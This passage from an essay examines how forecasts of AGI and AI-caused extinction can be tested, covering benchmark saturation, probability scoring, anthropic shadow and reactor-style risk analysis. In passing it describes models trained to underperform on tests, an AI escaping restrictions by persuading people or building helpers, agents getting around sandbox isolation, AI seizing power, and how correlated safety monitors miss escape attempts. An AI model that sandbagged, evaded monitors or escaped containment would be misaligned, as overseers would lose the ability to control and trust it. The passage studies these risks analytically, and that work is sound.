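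Once a threshold has consequences, people will also try to influence whether it is met. A developer that wanted to pass the test of 50 research projects could train its model on hundreds of similar projects, and the model's score might rise much faster than its ability to do new research. A developer that wanted to avoid new safeguards could train its model to do badly. Keeping the projects secret makes it harder to train on similar ones, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting flawed projects before the results are known.

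Good tests also become less useful as models improve. A higher score on a new test usually means a better model, but once models answer nearly every question correctly, the score stops rising even if they keep improving. Anterola and colleagues rejected a well-known set of cyber challenges because models already solved about 93 per cent of them, and rejected a set of questions about biological threats for a similar reason.

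FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, stopped being useful for tracking further progress after about fourteen months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Someone who had forecast in 2025 that no model would pass 90 per cent before 2030 would have learned clearly that they were wrong. But following progress into 2027 required a new test, because even a far better model could score at most 2.4 points higher than Astra.

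The two scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't account for a rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent, but they could easily decide a bet on whether a model would pass 50 per cent by a certain month. A forecast should therefore specify the version of the test and what happens if its makers correct it.

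Replacing a test that has become too easy also makes later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones, unless the makers run some of the same models on both tests. An index that combines many benchmarks can last longer, because its makers can add harder ones as models master the easy ones. That is one reason Anterola and colleagues chose such an index to measure the pace of progress. But whoever maintains the index has to check that adding a benchmark doesn't by itself change the trend.

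The last table sets out each defect with its repair and the questions that would remain.

| Defect | Repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Choose a number in advance, and publish the score along with the ruling | Whether anything important changes at that number |
| No measurement procedure | Publish the test, the scoring rule, the budget and the treatment of cheating | Whether the test resembles the real task, and how soon it will wear out |
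| No date | Give a deadline or a spread of dates | Whether an event that missed its deadline is late or never coming |
| Open-ended hedge | Give a probability or a narrow range | Whether the probability was right, until there are many similar forecasts |
| Condition that can always be called unmet | Have a judge rule on the condition before the outcome | What would have happened if the condition had been different |
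| Shifting definition | List the tasks, or let a panel vote under fixed rules | Whether the tasks or the panel capture what people cared about |
| Shifting comparison group | Name the people, their time and their tools | Which group matters for the decision at hand |
| Shifting reference class | Divide confidence among several classes in advance | Which class AI belongs to |
| Theory that absorbs every observation | Write down how likely each result is under the theory and its rival, and ask, as Lakatos did, whether each later change predicts anything new | Whether the rivals disagree about anything that people could observe in time |

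## Limits that come from the event being unprecedented

A forecaster can still learn little from the result of a claim about AI even if she words it perfectly, names a judge and writes down every likelihood in advance. AI has never caused human extinction and there has been no undisputed AGI, so she has no earlier cases to check her reasoning against. This creates four problems, which affect forecasts of AGI and of extinction differently.

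| Problem | Forecasts of AGI | Forecasts of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome can't refute a probability | Affected, unless the probability is close to 0 or 100 per cent | Affected in the same way |
| No past case shows how reliable the warning signs are | Affected until AGI arrives, and for some time afterwards | Always affected |
| The direct test could be the disaster | Not affected, unless the AGI is itself dangerous | Affected |
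| Nobody would be left to record the event | Not affected | Affected |

### One outcome and one probability

If someone gives AI a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show that the number was wrong. Popper recognised this as a serious difficulty for his account of science. Physicists need probability statements, but no set of results strictly contradicts one, since even a fair die could land on six a hundred times in a row.

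He answered that scientists should adopt a methodological rule and treat a probability as refuted in practice if they can repeatedly produce results that it makes extremely improbable. If a die lands on six in half of 600 throws, and does so again the next day, they should conclude that it is loaded rather than attribute both results to chance.

The rule works only for repeatable events. Popper first interpreted probabilities as frequencies in long sequences of events, which made it hard to say what the probability of a single event meant. He later defended a propensity theory, in which probabilities are objective properties of an experimental setup, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. On this theory, a die has a one-in-six tendency to land on six even if someone throws it once and then destroys it. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe this century could likewise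 be a real property of the world, but nobody could check the figure, because the century happens only once.

The usual substitute for repetition is to group many forecasts by the same person. Suppose none of the events she forecasts happen, and we reject her percentages once that result would have a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less if they were right. If the events are independent, we could reject "10 per cent" after 66 forecasts, "1 per cent" after 688 and "0.1 per cent" after 6,905. The forecasts also have to be comparable. A good record on elections and chip sales shows that she has sound general judgement, but not that she understands how a superintelligence would behave.

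This limit hardly applies to forecasts made with near certainty. If someone gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the first superintelligence will kill everyone by a stated date, and people are still alive on that date, that one outcome is enough for the forecast to reach the 1-in-1,000 cut-off. A forecast of 50 per cent would not reach it.

### Warning signs without a track record

Doctors know how well a screening test works because they have given it to thousands of people and later found out who had the disease. They can count how often the test missed the disease and how often it raised a false alarm. Nobody can count how often an indicator misses extinction caused by AI, because that has never happened. False alarms are hard to count too, since an indicator that triggers without a disaster may be early. A forecaster can make them easier to count by saying how soon the disaster should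 follow. But a count of false alarms still wouldn't show whether the indicator would trigger before a real disaster.

When a forecaster says that an indicator has a 60 per cent chance of triggering if a catastrophe is coming, the number comes from an argument rather than a count of past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. The first AGI would provide one case for testing indicators of AGI, but that would help only a little. If an indicator triggered before that one case, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Even if there were ten cases and it triggered before every one, the lower end would be only 69 per cent.

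Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think no set of past cases comes close to supporting such an estimate for AI. In their view, we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

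Theory lets astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids even though they have never seen an impact cause a global catastrophe. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control of it.

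Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds.

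Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record could show that her judgement of small probabilities deserves trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95 per cent confidence that F is the better forecaster would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only 1 per cent of events, and only slightly on those, so the difference in their scores is small compared with the variation due to luck.

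These numbers are huge because the example, oddly, has F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only where their forecasts do, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough with either score. About 1,000 would be enough if we looked only at events to which G gave a 1 per cent chance. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore detectable in principle, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "empirically undetectable". Their conclusion about AI still holds, because nobody has even ten comparable events.

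They also suspect that the estimates are too high. They note that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says zero and is wrong, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to err on the high side, and that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

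A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a person's confidence in anything. This criticism is partly mistaken, since they accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object to governments acting on probabilities that nobody can justify to the public.

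Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus who disclosed that connection, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. According to the forum's automatic summary of the post, such forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about progress, because they think a good record on AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well. But such a record, like that of the people who foresaw capable AI, wouldn't test whether that AI would kill anyone.

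Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat 3 per cent as a measurement. Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the policy. Both medians from the tournament could justify a safeguard with few downsides, just as a developer can reasonably add protections without knowing exactly how dangerous its model is. But if a ban would do more good than harm only when the risk exceeds 2 per cent, the decision depends on which group is right, and neither group has a track record that could establish that.

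### When the direct test could be the disaster

The most direct way to find out whether an AI more capable than all of humanity would kill us is to build one. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* whether researchers could study the question in theory instead. They examine the hypothesis Kovarik raised in the MIRI thread, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that measures become unreliable once people use them as targets.

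The argument they consider has four steps:

1. People can't fully specify what they value, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and environment. The AI might also kill people to stop them from objecting.
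4. Restrictions on what the AI may do would fail if it were powerful enough.

An AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles. In another thought experiment, someone draws a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tells it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or find a way out that nobody had foreseen.

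Kovarik and colleagues use a simpler dispute to work out what a useful model of this argument would need. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss because she has aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved. A model could get the distances wrong and still help them, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless, however accurate it is otherwise. Similarly, each step of the argument about AI requires a model to have a particular feature.

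| Step | What the model must have | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that aren't basic building blocks | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI disrupts its surroundings | Almost everything can be changed or dismantled | Gather Town, an online meeting space full of inert objects |
| The disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
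| Restrictions fail | At least one of the four ways out of the chalk circle | A model of the Earth built inside *Minecraft* |

A fifth condition is that whoever made or chose the model must have tried to represent reality. The rules of chess are a good model of the game but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

These five conditions concern whether a model is informative. To prove anything with a model, researchers also have to be able to solve it, meaning that an outstanding team could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world or even a Newtonian simulation of it.

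Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model can be both informative and solvable, because each condition a model must meet to be informative makes it more complicated. A model that nobody can solve might still be useful for experiments, but informative experiments may require increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real. They therefore think existing scientific methods might be unable to establish whether the risk exists.

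They show that each condition rules out some models, and they judge that together the conditions probably require a very complicated model. This does not prove that an informative model must be unsolvable, and someone could refute their judgement by building a solvable model that meets all five conditions. Future methods might also succeed where current ones fail, just as calculus would help Alice and Bob. Their argument does not show that the risk exists, and they take no position on that. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice, so it could be true even if no AI that people can build would ever be dangerous.

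Kovarik and colleagues also accept that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. Bob, for example, can check that the Moon moves without modelling the rocket. Such studies would not establish the whole argument, but a failure at any one step would defeat it. Even then, the hypothesis might be true for another reason, just as Alice's rocket might miss because it ran out of fuel.

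### Nobody left to keep the record

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that a forecast of extinction had come true. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a similar problem already distorts estimates of natural risks such as supervolcanoes and asteroids, because people can only observe a history that allowed them to exist, and the worst disasters are missing from it.

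Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On each, a supervolcano had a 50 per cent chance of erupting during the past million years, and an eruption had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. People also survive on the 500 planets without one. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with the disaster in their past is

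PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

In this example the true chance is 5.5 times the share that survivors find. If nobody could survive a disaster, survivors would never find one in their past, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of its risk. They apply this to the argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived 4.5 billion years of even more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. They reply that anyone alive to make this argument would have to find that the Earth had survived.

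Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that survival is evidence, because life would probably have ended long ago if eruptions were frequent and deadly. Suppose each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the geological record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, neither fatal. The table compares a true rate of one eruption every two periods with a true rate of one every eleven, which matches the record.

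| Chance of | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life surviving all 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% |
| Exactly two eruptions, if life survives | 28% | 1.9% |
| Both | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a record with two eruptions favours the higher rate by a factor of 15, but survival itself favours the lower rate by a factor of about 79,000. Combined, the record and survival favour the lower rate by a factor of about 5,200, the same factor we would get by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

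Thomas also imagines a Martian who has never been in danger and studies the Earth's history from a distance. Unlike us, she could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But she and we know the same facts about eruptions, so we should draw the same conclusion about how often they happen. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded that the simple method is probably fine, but acknowledged a high chance of having missed something. Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed principle about how to reason when an event affects how many observers there are. Still, his calculation seems right for the supervolcano, and it removes the main reason to think that survivors' evidence is systematically misleading.

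AI has no geological record, so neither calculation is of much direct use for it. Scoring the forecasts is a more practical difficulty. Suppose the true chance of extinction by 2050 is 20 per cent, and an alarmed forecaster says 20 per cent while a sceptic says 1 per cent. If anyone is alive in 2050 to compare them, the sceptic will have the better Brier score (0.0001 against 0.04, where lower is better), although the alarmed forecaster gave the true probability. Survivors could still interpret the result fairly by using the likelihood ratio, which is 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24 in the sceptic's favour. That is much weaker evidence than the 400-fold difference in Brier scores suggests.

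People can bet on extinction only if the person who expects it is paid in advance. A sceptic might pay an alarmed forecaster $100 now and collect $200 in 2050 if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, the forecaster should accept only if she thinks extinction by then is more likely than not, so her response to one such offer shows whether her estimate is above or below 50 per cent.

Forecasts of AGI avoid this problem if people survive its arrival. So do forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a million people or ruins an economy, since survivors could compare forecasts, examine the cause and work out which warnings came first.

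### What people can still test

The steps in Kovarik and colleagues' argument are the most obvious place to begin. To test the fourth, researchers could put successive models in the same sealed environment, with the same restrictions, and count how often they get out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have already shown that models can get around isolation that their developers relied on. If the argument is right, escapes should become more common as models improve and the restrictions stay the same. If they became rarer over several generations, that step would look weaker, although a far more capable AI might still succeed. (Models that recognise the test would complicate the count.)

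Researchers can also look for events that are more likely under one theory than under its rivals. For example, people who expect a catastrophe may expect control over AI to fail gradually, with serious accidents first, or suddenly, with no more warning signs than there would be if AI were safe. The table starts with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, split equally between gradual and sudden failure. The event is a major accident within ten years in which AI acts against its developers' instructions. All the numbers are illustrative.

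| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a major accident | After an accident | After ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control | 10% | 0.9 | 33% | 1% |
| Sudden loss of control | 10% | 0.2 | 7% | 11% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 0.2 | 59% | 88% |

Ten years without a major accident would almost rule out the gradual hypothesis and lower the estimated total risk from 20 to about 12 per cent. The probability of the sudden hypothesis would hardly change, because both it and the hypothesis that AI is safe predict a decade without a major accident.

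Smaller AI failures could also help people estimate how often larger ones will happen, as with asteroid impacts. Suppose 100 AI accidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage, and each tenfold increase in damage makes accidents one fifth as common. Accidents causing at least $1 trillion would then happen about once every 156 years. If each tenfold increase made them one quarter as common, they would happen about once every 41 years. Researchers could narrow this range by counting accidents more carefully, but they would still be assuming that the largest accidents have the same kinds of causes as the smallest. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids but much less certain for AI, because an AI deliberately seizing power would differ from a software fault in more than scale.

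### The comparison with nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers also had to assess a disaster before they had much experience of it. In 1975, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a US government study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Its analysts couldn't base this estimate on past meltdowns at large power reactors, so they listed the sequences of failures that might lead to one and estimated the probability of each failure.

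Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every 20 years and melts down only if two backup generators then fail. Engineers have started generators of this type thousands of times and know that each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 5 in a million a year. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that whatever cut the power has flooded both generators, the chance of a meltdown is 11 times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

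AI researchers can copy much of this method. They can list the steps by which a model might cause a disaster, measure how often it attempts the early ones, and test how often each safeguard stops it. They should also look for anything that could defeat several safeguards at once. If three monitoring programs each catch 90 per cent of escape attempts and their mistakes are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. That rises to one in ten if the monitors are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes.

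The comparison with reactors breaks down for the parts that engineers can test in advance. A backup generator behaves much the same in a drill as in an emergency, and it doesn't look for the weakest point in the reactor's defences. A capable AI might look for weak points in its safeguards, so a safeguard's success rate against today's models could be a poor predictor of how well it would work against a more capable model. Reactors also run for decades with few changes to their basic design, while AI companies replace their leading models within months, often before anyone has collected much data on the old ones.

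Engineers can also correct their estimates after an accident. Several hundred reactors have operated, and the meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima revealed failures that analysts had missed or underestimated. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's warning that, for rare disasters, the chance that the analysis is wrong often matters more than the risk it calculates. If an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1 per cent chance of being so wrong that the real risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. Reactor engineers can reduce that 1 per cent by studying past accidents. An analyst estimating the risk of extinction from AI can do the same for the early steps towards it, but has to use judgement to put a number on the last step, and the final estimate depends on that number.
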